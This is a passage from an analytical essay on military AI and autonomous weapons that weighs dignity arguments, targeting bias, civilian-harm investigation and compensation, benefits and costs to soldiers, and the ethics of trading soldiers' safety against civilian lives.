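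In *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, Chengeta gives a further reason to accept step 2, drawing on ubuntu, a southern African idea of humanity in which a person is a person through other people. If people owe one another recognition, killing someone without any human attention denies them even the minimal recognition that one enemy can give another.

Chengeta also responds to scholars who would exclude the concept of humanity from the debate as too vague, pointing out that it already influences human rights law, the law of war and international criminal law. This is a fair reply, since the law of war tolerates other vague terms, including "excessive" in the proportionality rule. But lawyers have argued about excessive harm through decades of cases, and have had far fewer cases in which to work out what dignity requires of a weapon.

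### Artillery, mines and being judged by a machine

Critics object that the victims of older weapons get no hearing either. A gunner who shells a map reference ten kilometres away does not know the people there. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps after the soldier who laid it has died. If step 2 shows that autonomous weapons are wrong, it seems to show the same of mines, artillery and most bombing. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has made this kind of objection. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, advised fellow campaigners in 2019 not to rely on dignity alone.

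Defenders of the dignity argument can accept the comparison with mines, since most states have joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the treaty only weakly supports their argument, because its stated purpose is to end the deaths and injuries that mines cause, mostly among civilians and often years after a war.

Artillery is harder to dismiss. A defender could say that somebody decides on each bombardment and has to consider who is likely to be there. Step 2 would then require attention to the particular attack rather than to each person. A ten-minute mission over a valley that the officer has just watched would meet that requirement, but a six-hour search for people across a district would not, because nobody could consider who might come within range.

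A better reply is that an autonomous weapon, unlike an artillery shell, sorts people into those it will attack and those it will spare, using features such as shape, movement or a face. On this view, the wrong is leaving that judgement to something that cannot understand it. The difference is real, and the argument fits Asaro's comparison with a trial.

If the wrong lies in being judged by a machine, a weapon that recognises children and spares them would commit it, but a barrage that kills everyone in a village would not. Defenders of the argument can answer this awkward consequence by saying that the barrage is far worse for other reasons, and that dignity was never meant to be the only test. The argument also applies beyond autonomous weapons. When an officer has one minute to approve what the software proposes, the family in the house seems to suffer the same wrong, because the officer's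 approval does nothing for them.

Human attention can be degrading. The drone operators in Kherson considered their victims individually and attacked them anyway. These attacks weaken the suggestion that people killed by other people generally die with their dignity respected. They do not refute step 2, which is only the claim that human consideration is necessary.

The dignity argument is strongest against weapons that search a wide area for people to attack, and very weak against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Someone could also accept that weapons that target people violate dignity and still think that saving enough lives would justify using them.

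### Who bears the errors

Errors can also fall much more heavily on some groups than on others. Suppose software scans 10,000 homes in which no fighters live. It wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 homes that belong to the city's majority (1 percent) and 120 of the 2,000 that belong to a minority (6 percent). The overall error rate is 2 percent, but the minority receives three-fifths of the false alarms with only a fifth of the homes.

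*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) suggests that "bias" could refer to systemically skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". Some differences are justified. If most fighters live in one district, accurate software will flag more homes there. In the invented city, the sign of bias is that innocent households face different risks.

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to how people use a system. In the house case, police or soldiers may have long treated one group as suspect, so the old files are mostly about its members. Developers may have trained the software mostly on pictures of another group's homes. Officers may then check its proposals less carefully in a neighbourhood they already distrust. Fixing the training data would not fix the other two problems.

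Good figures on unequal error come mostly from civilian technology. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Some algorithms showed much smaller differences, and current systems are more accurate. Armed forces have published little that would allow a similar comparison of targeting software.

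Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias in targeting is subtler than policy debates suggest and can affect compliance with distinction, proportionality and especially precautions. Software that mistakes walled homes for enemy positions makes distinction harder. If the software assumes that four people live in a house shared by three generations, an officer relying on it will underestimate civilian deaths and may misjudge proportionality. Precautions require people to act on what they know. A commander who learns that the software often fails in one neighbourhood should demand more verification there, even if its average accuracy is high.

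Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, warns that AI both replicates and amplifies human bias. Feedback is one way it could amplify bias. If false alarms bring more drones to a neighbourhood, the extra footage will show more behaviour that looks suspicious and produce more alarms. Meanwhile, fighters in a less closely watched district may go unnoticed.

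Blanchard and Bruun include flawed assessments of humanitarian needs among the possible consequences of bias. A community poorly represented in the data could therefore suffer more mistaken strikes and then receive less aid.

Countries also have unequal influence over these weapons. According to the ICRC essay, the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025, and the capacity to build autonomous weapons is similarly concentrated. People in poorer countries may be harmed by errors in systems whose designers never had to consult them.

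Measuring error rates for each group would help, but it requires records of who belongs to which group. A community that already lives under constant surveillance has good reason to oppose its occupier collecting more data about it, even to make the software fairer. Testers could avoid part of this problem by comparing error rates between districts or types of building instead of ethnic groups.

### Investigation after a strike

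Survivors regain some agency if they can take part in an investigation, where they can name the dead, explain who lived in the house and challenge the official account. In April 2018 an American air strike near El Burr, in Somalia, killed a woman and a child. About seven years later, the Department of War report for 2025 acknowledged a third victim, a teenage boy, because civil society groups had submitted new information.

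The same report attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three American air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. Al-Monitor's *US military operations killed 153 civilians* (2026) compares this with two deaths in the Pentagon's assessment for 2024. The units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites in Yemen, because the area was contested. For the strike near Saada, the published table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text reverses the numbers. The totals match the table.

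The report does not indicate whether AI helped to select these targets, so it is evidence about redress in general. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for investigations of two of the Yemen strikes as possible war crimes. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

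How a military classifies the dead can also determine whether their relatives get an investigation. The department counted no civilian deaths in its 2025 strikes on boats that it linked to "narco-terrorists". Officials criticised this omission in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). Relatives of a man killed on one of these boats would have to overturn his classification before the military would treat him as a civilian casualty.

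The US capacity to investigate civilian harm shrank sharply in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a civilian-protection programme dating from 2022. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. Work on a shared database of civilian harm also stopped. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), officials say the centre still had nine staff in July 2026 and could not investigate major incidents such as the school strike in Minab.

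The centre has meanwhile developed an AI assistant. The Department of War says the assistant helped staff validate information about civilians in 97 percent less time during an exercise. Faster validation could be very useful before a strike, but the figure does not measure accuracy, and software that analyses existing data does not replace talking to survivors. Such conversations were already rare before the cuts. In November 2024, US Central Command presented a case study of its first interview with a harmed person under the programme.

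Airwars records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country takes more measures to minimise civilian harm. Senior officers had advised him to keep the civilian-protection programme that he cut, and by August a partial restoration was possible (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

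### Compensation and "war torts"

Governments sometimes make ex gratia payments to victims, which are payments made without accepting legal liability. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and early 2007. After each of the three Yemen strikes, it decided that a payment would not be appropriate, and the Department of War report gives no reasons. The department describes such payments as expressions of sympathy that are not legally required or meant to compensate for the loss.

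An ex gratia payment can help a family rebuild, but it gives them little agency because the military decides whether to offer it and the family cannot insist on an explanation or appeal. A legal right to claim would let the family start the process and oblige the state to respond.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposes such a system in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation. Unlike criminal law, which punishes guilty people, tort law can make someone pay for the damage from a dangerous activity even if nobody deserves punishment. Crootof would hold states responsible for "war torts", defined as serious violations of the law of war, whether or not any individual had committed a war crime.

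Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons, so that the state pays without anyone having to prove carelessness. If victims had to prove negligence, they would need to find a fault in the design, testing or use of a secret system, and would bear the cost of every accident in which nobody was careless. Strict liability moves that cost to the state, which gives it a reason to use the weapons less often as well as more carefully. The state could still defend itself by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

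The USS Vincennes case illustrates the advantage of strict liability. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter, which contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues. Under strict liability for the system's use, the families would not have had to prove which account was right. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. This is plausible, but one settlement after eight years is weak evidence.

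The 2016 proposal would apply strict liability only to autonomous weapons. This leaves a loophole, because a state could avoid strict liability by adding an officer who approves each target within seconds. The family in the house would then again have to prove fault. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, which would close most of this loophole. The family could claim compensation even if the strike was proportionate and the officer had judged it carefully.

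Paying for lawful harm is more controversial. A government may reasonably object to compensating the neighbours when enemy fighters chose to shoot from a family home. One answer is that the neighbours did not choose this either, and that a state expecting a military benefit from the strike should help bear the losses it causes. Another concern is that a rich state might come to treat compensation as a fee for careless attacks, so criminal liability would have to remain for reckless and deliberate ones, as Crootof intends.

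Claimants would still need evidence that a particular state caused the harm, and a court that could hear them. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of people who lack the money or safety to do so. Few powerful states would accept one soon, and Crootof concedes that states have shown little interest in international tort law. A state could start alone by letting foreign victims sue it in its own courts. To make that right usable, it would also have to keep records of the software's proposals and of who approved the strike, and let a judge see them.

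## What military personnel gain and what it costs them

Armed forces adopt uncrewed and AI systems partly to protect their own people and lighten their work. Some of these gains come from remote operation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, but are easily credited to AI. For example, a radio-controlled cart with no AI can spare a soldier a walk under fire.

### Less exposure to fire

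The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where small Russian attack drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near much of the front. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Ukraine now sends ground robots, which are small uncrewed vehicles, on many of these journeys. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

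In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade also says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Bidochko describes the rescue of a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive. Many rescuers could have died if teams had been sent down the same route.

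The number of missions does not measure how many soldiers were spared, because a brigade that delivers ten times as much as before is probably making many trips that it would never have ordered soldiers to make on foot. Units also have a reason to run as many missions as possible, since verified missions earn them points that they can exchange for equipment. A Ukrainian General Staff model from 2024 estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. That figure is a best-case forecast. Bidochko adds that it reflects Ukraine's particular war, with a static front, too few soldiers and supply routes under constant surveillance.

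Russia seems to gain in the same way. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. If so, the robots had been doing supply runs that soldiers would otherwise have done. But the tally from Ukraine's General Staff is 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022, so either at least one of the Ukrainian figures is wrong or they count different things.

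Nearly all of this protection comes from the operator's distance from the fighting. Ground robots are mostly remotely operated, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains, so the operator survives if the robot is destroyed. The head of one robotics company estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Each extra drone generally needs another operator, so robots move people out of danger without greatly reducing how many people an army needs.

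Remote operators may also be closer to the fighting than the term suggests. Many early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while RAND describes a battlefield where the enemy can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. An operator two to five kilometres from the robot is safer than a driver, but can still be hit. Satellite links allow operators to work from further back, but Russia has begun to jam them.

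AI could add to this protection by letting a robot continue or return when it loses contact with its operator, or by letting one person supervise several machines. So far it mostly helps with narrower tasks. For example, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Ukrainian ground robots that use AI to help operators spot enemy soldiers at longer range.

### Dull and dirty work

American planners have long described the jobs best suited to machines as "dull, dirty, or dangerous", a phrase that Deveraux traces to a 2005 Pentagon strategy for uncrewed aircraft. One dull mission is flying a fixed path to collect electromagnetic data. A machine can do this for longer than a crew can stay alert, which frees the crew to rest or do work that needs more thought. Dirty missions expose people to chemical or biological weapons. Deveraux gives no figures for how much rest crews have gained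 or how much exposure they have avoided.

AI saves people from having to sit through recordings after a flight. It makes less difference during the flight if the path is fixed, because an autopilot is enough. Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May 2026 that AI tools let analysts share information in seconds when it could normally take hours.

Remote operation can create dull work, as automation has for air defence crews. A Ukrainian robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from about 12 kilometres away. Nobody had to carry a stretcher through a minefield, but the mission needed a working control link and people to operate the robot.

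### Faster warning

Conley's clearest example of a gain from AI was a tool that warned aircraft over Iran about threats. On the first day of Operation Epic Fury, a small team used AI to convert top-secret threat intelligence to a lower classification that crews could receive. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the software took two or three seconds, while people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get the intelligence to a cockpit or a drone's control station. In 20 to 30 minutes, an aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 200 to 300 kilometres, far enough to fly into range of a missile battery that someone on its own side already knew about.

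Conley said the command had data indicating that it had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but gave no number. Some were Reaper drones, which carry no crew, so counting the aircraft would overstate the lives saved. GC REAIM insists that claims about what military AI can offer must not rest on unverified assertions. By that standard, the time saved is a plausible gain that still needs supporting data, and the number of lives saved is unknown.

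### Less overload and more options

Battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks, have to follow a lot of information at once. A US Air Force general who sat at one of their screens during a DASH experiment called it "an eye-opening experience". In the DASH series, software teams built planning tools and officers tried them in simulated battles.

| Experiment, 2025 | People without AI | AI tools |
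|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of plans viable | Under a minute; 97 percent viable for the best tools |

The DASH 2 times come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and the DASH 3 results come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account. The speed is impressive and clearly due to AI. The quality comparison is less fair, because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The errors in DASH 2 were also subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. DASH 3 did not fully simulate weather, and organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields. Its 97 percent result is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making that kind of mistake. *USAF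 Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that a follow-up in 2026 again found faster decisions.

More plans can mean more work for the officers who review them. According to the U.S. Department of War, two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each of one company's solutions would need over 100 hours. In practice, software would have to select the few that the officer sees. A commander has a wider choice only if those few differ in ways that matter, such as one plan that risks more aircraft and another that takes longer.

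An officer in DASH 3 described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Using the tool to draft plans in this way leaves people time to think. Ukrainian officers report a similar benefit from the network around their robots. A shared live picture lets them coordinate units directly without waiting for approval from above, and junior officers decide how to carry out the commander's intent. This benefit comes more from communications and delegation than from AI.

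### Lost skill

An officer who only edits the software's drafts may gradually lose the ability to write a plan. Noticing what a draft has left out takes the same ability, so the officer may also get worse at checking drafts.

Some of the better evidence that skills can fade in this way comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22 percent when they worked without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. Battle managers may lose skill at a different rate, but armies have an extra reason to worry because an enemy will try to jam or deceive the software.

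Moral judgement may fade as well. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler takes up the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that moral judgement is a skill people develop through practice. Suppose the officer has spent two years approving houses that software ranked and scored. The officer has made thousands of decisions but has rarely had to work out whether the danger to a patrol justified the danger to a family, and will have little experience of answering that question if the software fails. Vallor's view is a plausible argument about how people learn, but it is not a measurement of officers. The remedy it suggests is to make officers practise on hard cases without the software's answer.

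### Errors that endanger their own side

Soldiers depend on the systems that protect them. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed three allied airmen, and less obvious failures can be dangerous too. If a plan assigns the wrong sensor for the weather, a crew may fly into defended airspace and fail to find its target. If pilots expect a warning within seconds, they may assume the route is safe when none comes.

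Evacuation robots shift danger from the stretcher team to the patient. During the rescue near Pokrovsk, a drone hit the robot and the operators briefly lost contact with it. The wounded soldier survived, but a patient on a stranded robot has nobody alongside to stop the bleeding or drag them into cover. The stretcher team gains the most from the robot, but the patient also gains if no team could have come. That seems to have been the case near Pokrovsk, where commanders had judged the route too dangerous for a conventional vehicle.

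### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Physical distance does not prevent it. Filler points out that drone operators may watch a person for a long time in high definition and then see the results of the strike, so they see more of the killing than a gunner does.

Distance may reduce psychological harm overall. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 percent had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They contrasted this with rates of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment. But post-traumatic stress differs from moral injury, and operators who feared for their careers may have played down their symptoms.

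AI could reduce or increase the distress officers feel about killing. If software watches a house before a strike, the officer sees less of the people inside and may be less disturbed by their deaths. But the officer may also learn a week later that a family lived there, and that another minute would have been enough to notice. Officers can feel this guilt even if they had no real control.

Filler warns against treating moral injury purely as a harm to minimise, because people who are distressed by killing are also more aware of its seriousness, which restrains them. The warning is right about indifference, since an officer who feels nothing about a strike is less likely to look for a reason to refuse one. But it is a poor reason to leave soldiers to suffer, because severe distress may impair their judgement. An armed force can ask officers to take each death seriously and also provide treatment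 for those whom the work has injured.

### Who gets the blame

A person in Elish's "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the system. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious errors, but other people had designed the automation and the training that left them poorly prepared.

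The officer in the house case is in much the same position. If the family dies, investigators will find in the log that the officer approved the strike after 52 seconds, but not who decided how many officers would be on duty or who kept the model's test results secret. Better logs of the final decision could make this worse unless armed forces record the earlier decisions just as carefully.

Filler looks at the same problem from the top of the hierarchy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

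1. Responsibility for using force belongs to the people with authority over it, and they cannot pass it to a tool.
2. AI divides a lethal decision into technical steps such as classifying, scoring and recommending. Everyone involved can then see themselves as a contributor and not as the person who decided.
3. A confidence score or a certificate allows a leader to feel that the system authorised the strike. The software becomes a "synthetic scapegoat".
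4. Leaders can also say that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down to the operators.
5. AI can therefore act as a "moral car wash", from which leaders emerge feeling clean although their authority has not changed.

Step 3 has some experimental support, since cadets felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI was involved, but the cadets were junior and the argument is about senior leaders. Step 4 describes a temptation that a military can resist. Filler's own example is the US Navy, which will relieve a captain of command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. The Navy faults her for failing to build a crew that could sail safely without her. By that rule, a commander who gave the officer one minute per house would be responsible for setting that limit.

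Filler attributes any accountability gap to what institutions choose or neglect to do, not to the technology. Even when nobody could have foreseen an error, Filler places the fault in the decision to use the system, because commanders may not use one whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the conditions at hand. This closes the gap but places a heavy burden on commanders, who must either give up many of the most capable models or accept blame for surprises they had no practical way to prevent. Accepting that blame would put them in a crumple zone of their own, although they would at least have had the power to refuse to use the system.

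### Safer is not the same as more in control

The danger military personnel face and the agency they have can change independently. Suppose a pilot receives a warning about a missile battery and decides whether to turn back, go around it or continue. The warning makes the pilot safer and gives them a choice they would not otherwise have had. If the software instead turned the aircraft by itself and gave no reason, the pilot might be just as safe but would no longer make that decision. This loss of agency may be worth accepting when a missile is seconds away.

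In the house case, working from a distant command post keeps the officer out of physical danger. The officer still faces the one-minute limit, the rectangle on the screen and a colleague who will approve whatever the officer refuses. An officer standing in the street with the patrol would be in far more danger, but might hear children inside the house.

Keeping soldiers safe can also give the officer more agency over the use of force. If a ground robot watches the house while the patrol stays back, waiting no longer puts soldiers' lives at risk. The officer could take an hour to decide, or have the robot move to another window. But if the commander uses the extra time to add more houses to the list, the officer could again have only one minute, even though no patrol is in danger.

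## How to weigh losses to affected people against gains to personnel

A robot that lets the patrol stay back and gives the officer an hour to decide makes both the soldiers and the family safer, so nobody has to choose between them. Many decisions about targeting software are harder because taking longer over each house may keep soldiers in danger longer, while hurrying may mean that more families die or lose the chance to explain who they are.

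### What counts in law

Under the proportionality rule, an attacker weighs expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the military advantage, but does not have to count civilians' loss of agency. If a family avoids funerals for fear of drones, or never learns that software marked its home, a commander has no duty to weigh that loss. Some lawyers would include severe mental injury, such as post-traumatic stress, if it is measurable and results from a particular attack. That would help few of the people who described life under drones in Pakistan, because much of their fear came from constant surveillance rather than any single strike.

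Lawyers also disagree about what counts as the military advantage to be weighed against civilian harm. If a strike on the house would save soldiers in the patrol, the officer may want to count their survival as part of that advantage, which could make a larger number of civilian deaths lawful. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, finds that international law is unclear about how far a state may go to protect its soldiers if this significantly increases civilian casualties.

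In background material for a 2016 meeting of legal experts, the ICRC described a wide range of opinion on force protection. Some lawyers leave the attacker's own casualties out of the balance, because they think civilians would otherwise lose protection whenever an army became more anxious about its soldiers. Others routinely include them, since an army that loses people and equipment in an attack gains less advantage from it. Lawyers who take a middle position include them only if saving soldiers is a "concrete and direct" advantage of the attack, as the treaty requires of any advantage in the balance.

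*The Principle of Proportionality* (Geiss, 2012) illustrates the middle position with a tank. Destroying a tank that is firing at one's own troops also saves those troops, whereas destroying it as it drives through a village only removes the tank. Most experts at the meeting accepted this reasoning for troops under fire and for others who fire in their support.

Many of the experts rejected counting force protection as a military advantage in operations planned in advance. They argued that an army can preserve its troops by calling off the operation, so the operation itself does not provide that advantage. They also saw a risk of manipulation, because a commander could justify more civilian deaths by sending more soldiers into danger. A few experts would still count force protection in every attack. When they ratified Additional Protocol I, Australia and New Zealand declared that military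 advantage includes the security of attacking forces.

One of those few experts still set a limit, using NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo as an example. Suppose destroying a target would justify at most five civilian deaths. Flying low would kill five civilians and endanger the pilot, while flying high would kill seven and keep the pilot safe. The expert thought the air force could not justify the seven deaths by adding the pilot's safety to the value of the target.

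In the house case, most of the experts would let the officer count the soldiers' lives if fighters inside were shooting at the patrol, but many would not if the patrol was in danger only because a commander had planned a raid on the street. The officer cannot tell from a score of 92 percent why the patrol is in danger.

Force protection has a clearer role in the duty to take feasible precautions, where a threat to the patrol can justify a quicker check of the house. But the threat cannot make a strike lawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive. The lawyer Stefan Oeter, whom Geiss cites, warns that as technology gets better at keeping soldiers out of danger, armies will tend to consider more civilian harm justified.

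Two further proposals, neither of them about lost agency, would change what is weighed. The Lieber Institute's *Civilian Protection as an Element of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* argues that preventing harm to the attacker's own civilians should count as military advantage. *When you have to shoot, shoot!* proposes reading the law to give weight to the lives of combatants on both sides, including the enemy fighters in the house.

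### Whose lives come first?

Much of the moral debate, as Bohrer notes, concerns an ethics code by two Israeli thinkers. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general, published their principles for fighting terrorism in 2005. Their case for putting soldiers first can be set out as follows:

1. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and a state needs a compelling reason to endanger any citizen's life.
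2. A state has stronger duties to protect its own citizens than to protect foreigners outside its control.
3. If a state does not control an area, it is not responsible for the fact that terrorists live among civilians there.
4. In such an area, the state should therefore put reducing harm to its soldiers ahead of reducing harm to bystanders.

The conclusion applies only outside the state's effective control. Within areas the state controls, Kasher and Yadlin rank bystanders above soldiers. An army whose targeting software uses data from the army's own checkpoints and street cameras would find it hard to deny that it controls the area.

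Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers fighting among enemy civilians should take as much care as if those civilians were their own citizens. They imagined Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz and considered different groups of captives, from Israelis to villagers from southern Lebanon. In each case, they argued, Israeli soldiers should accept the same risk to avoid killing the captives. They reasoned that what matters in war is whether a person threatens others, whatever their nationality, and that soldiers carry weapons and are trained to use them, while the captives are unarmed and untrained.

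This is a good reply to steps 2 and 3. A state may rescue its own citizens first when it cannot rescue everyone, but a strike on the house kills the family rather than merely failing to rescue them. Step 1 is harder to dismiss, since a nineteen-year-old conscript may have had no more choice about being in that street than the family. But that gives no reason to favour the conscript over unarmed people who are equally unwilling to be there.

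David Luban, in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, also holds that soldiers owe enemy civilians the same care they owe their own civilians when the danger comes from the soldiers' own fire. This doesn't settle how much risk soldiers must accept. Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that they need not take risks that would doom the mission. An expert told the ICRC meeting that guidance on "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan required international troops to accept some casualties of their own to reduce civilian deaths, and that other commanders criticised it.

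Jeff McMahan's answer depends on what the soldiers are fighting for. If their cause is unjust, they should not be in the street, and their safety is a poor reason for killing a family. If they have come to save the residents from a massacre, the residents stand to gain from the operation, so it is fairer to ask the residents to share its risks. The family has a stronger claim against the soldiers if it gains nothing from the war and is merely in the way. This seems right in principle but is hard to turn into a procedure, because almost every army thinks its cause is just and a ministry buys software years before it knows which war it will fight.

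Bradley Strawser's *Moral Predators* (2010) starts from what commanders owe their subordinates and argues that nobody should order a person to take a lethal risk that does nothing to help achieve a good goal. For example, an army should not send a soldier to defuse a bomb if a robot can do it. The paper concludes that armies have a duty to use remotely controlled drones instead of crewed aircraft if the drones can do the job as well and as justly. The duty holds only if the safer method does not violate justice or make the world worse. The argument therefore strongly supports using the evacuation robots in Ukraine, but it does not by itself support protecting soldiers at the expense of civilians.

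### A choice between slow and fast

Suppose an armed force must check a long list of houses. Under slow review, officers watch the video and call the patrols, which have to wait within range of the enemy. Under fast approval, officers mostly rely on the software.

| Expected deaths over the campaign | Slow review | Fast approval |
|---|---|---|
| The force's own soldiers | 2 | 0.5 |
| Civilians | 3 | 6 |

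Compared with fast approval, slow review results in 1.5 more soldiers' deaths and three fewer civilian deaths. If *w* is the weight of a civilian life relative to a soldier's, the total loss is 2 + 3*w* under slow review and 0.5 + 6*w* under fast approval. These are equal when *w* is 0.5, so slow review is better whenever a civilian life counts for more than half as much as a soldier's.

Anyone who gives the lives equal weight should choose slow review, which leads to five deaths instead of 6.5. Margalit and Walzer would choose it too. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking supports fast approval if the houses are outside the state's control and slow review if they are inside it. Strawser's duty to avoid unnecessary risk does not support fast approval here, because the method that is safer for soldiers leads to more deaths overall. Whichever method the force chooses, each strike must still be lawful,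 and a low death total for the campaign cannot excuse a strike that was expected to cause excessive harm.

The choice is as sensitive to the estimates as to the values. If all the other figures stay the same, the weight at which slow review becomes better changes quickly with the number of civilians expected to die under fast approval:

| Civilian deaths under fast approval | Slow review is better if a civilian life counts for more than |
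|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 of a soldier's life |
| 5 | 0.75 of a soldier's life |
| 4 | 1.5 soldiers' lives |
| 3 | No weight is high enough |

A force that values all lives equally but fails to count two of the six civilian deaths would wrongly choose fast approval. Undercounts of that size are realistic. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five American-led coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

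The figures for soldiers may also be wrong, because civilian deaths can put soldiers in danger later. Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) estimated that in Afghanistan, a typical incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more violent incidents in the district over the next six weeks. They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq. If the three extra civilian deaths under fast approval led to attacks that killed 1.5 soldiers, the force would have gained nothing for its own personnel.

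The experts at the ICRC meeting discussed a similar problem, in which a strike on an enemy commander in a taxi would also kill the driver and four other passengers. Relatives of the dead might then join the enemy, and residents might stop passing on information. The experts agreed that these effects matter to a military operation but hesitated to say that they matter in law. A commander could therefore comply with the proportionality rule without considering the resulting harm to other soldiers.

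Now suppose that better software reduces the expected civilian deaths under fast approval from six to three, the same as under slow review. Fast approval then saves 1.5 soldiers without any more expected civilian deaths, so it is preferable on deaths alone, whatever weight a civilian life has, and the only remaining objection to it is the loss of human agency.

### Putting lost agency on a scale

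To see how much lost agency might matter, suppose officers using slow review telephone 300 innocent households, which can then explain who they are. Under fast approval nobody calls, but the software clears these households just as reliably. The families are equally safe under fast approval, but they cannot influence a decision that could kill them.

The most direct method is to measure lost agency in the same units as deaths. If fast approval saves 1.5 soldiers but denies 300 households the chance to explain themselves, slow review is better only when each household's loss is worse than 1/200 of a soldier's death. Health economists make similar comparisons by asking how many years of life people would give up to avoid a disability. Researchers could ask residents how much extra risk of death they would accept for a phone call before a strike.

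The calculation is useful because a force that chooses fast approval already acts as if the loss were smaller than one two-hundredth, and someone should have to defend that assumption. But the answers would be hard to interpret. People who have lived under surveillance for years may no longer expect anyone to consult them, and so may put a low value on being consulted. Many would also value the call mainly because it might prevent a mistaken strike, and the totals already include deaths from mistaken strikes.

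Adding up small losses has another awkward result. If fast approval saves 1.5 soldiers and each household's loss counts as one thousandth of a soldier's death, fast approval is better when 300 households are affected, because their losses add up to 0.3 deaths. With 3,000 households, the losses add up to three deaths and slow review is better, even though no household loses more than before. It seems wrong to let soldiers die for the sake of phone calls just because many calls are at stake.

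### Limits that gains cannot buy off

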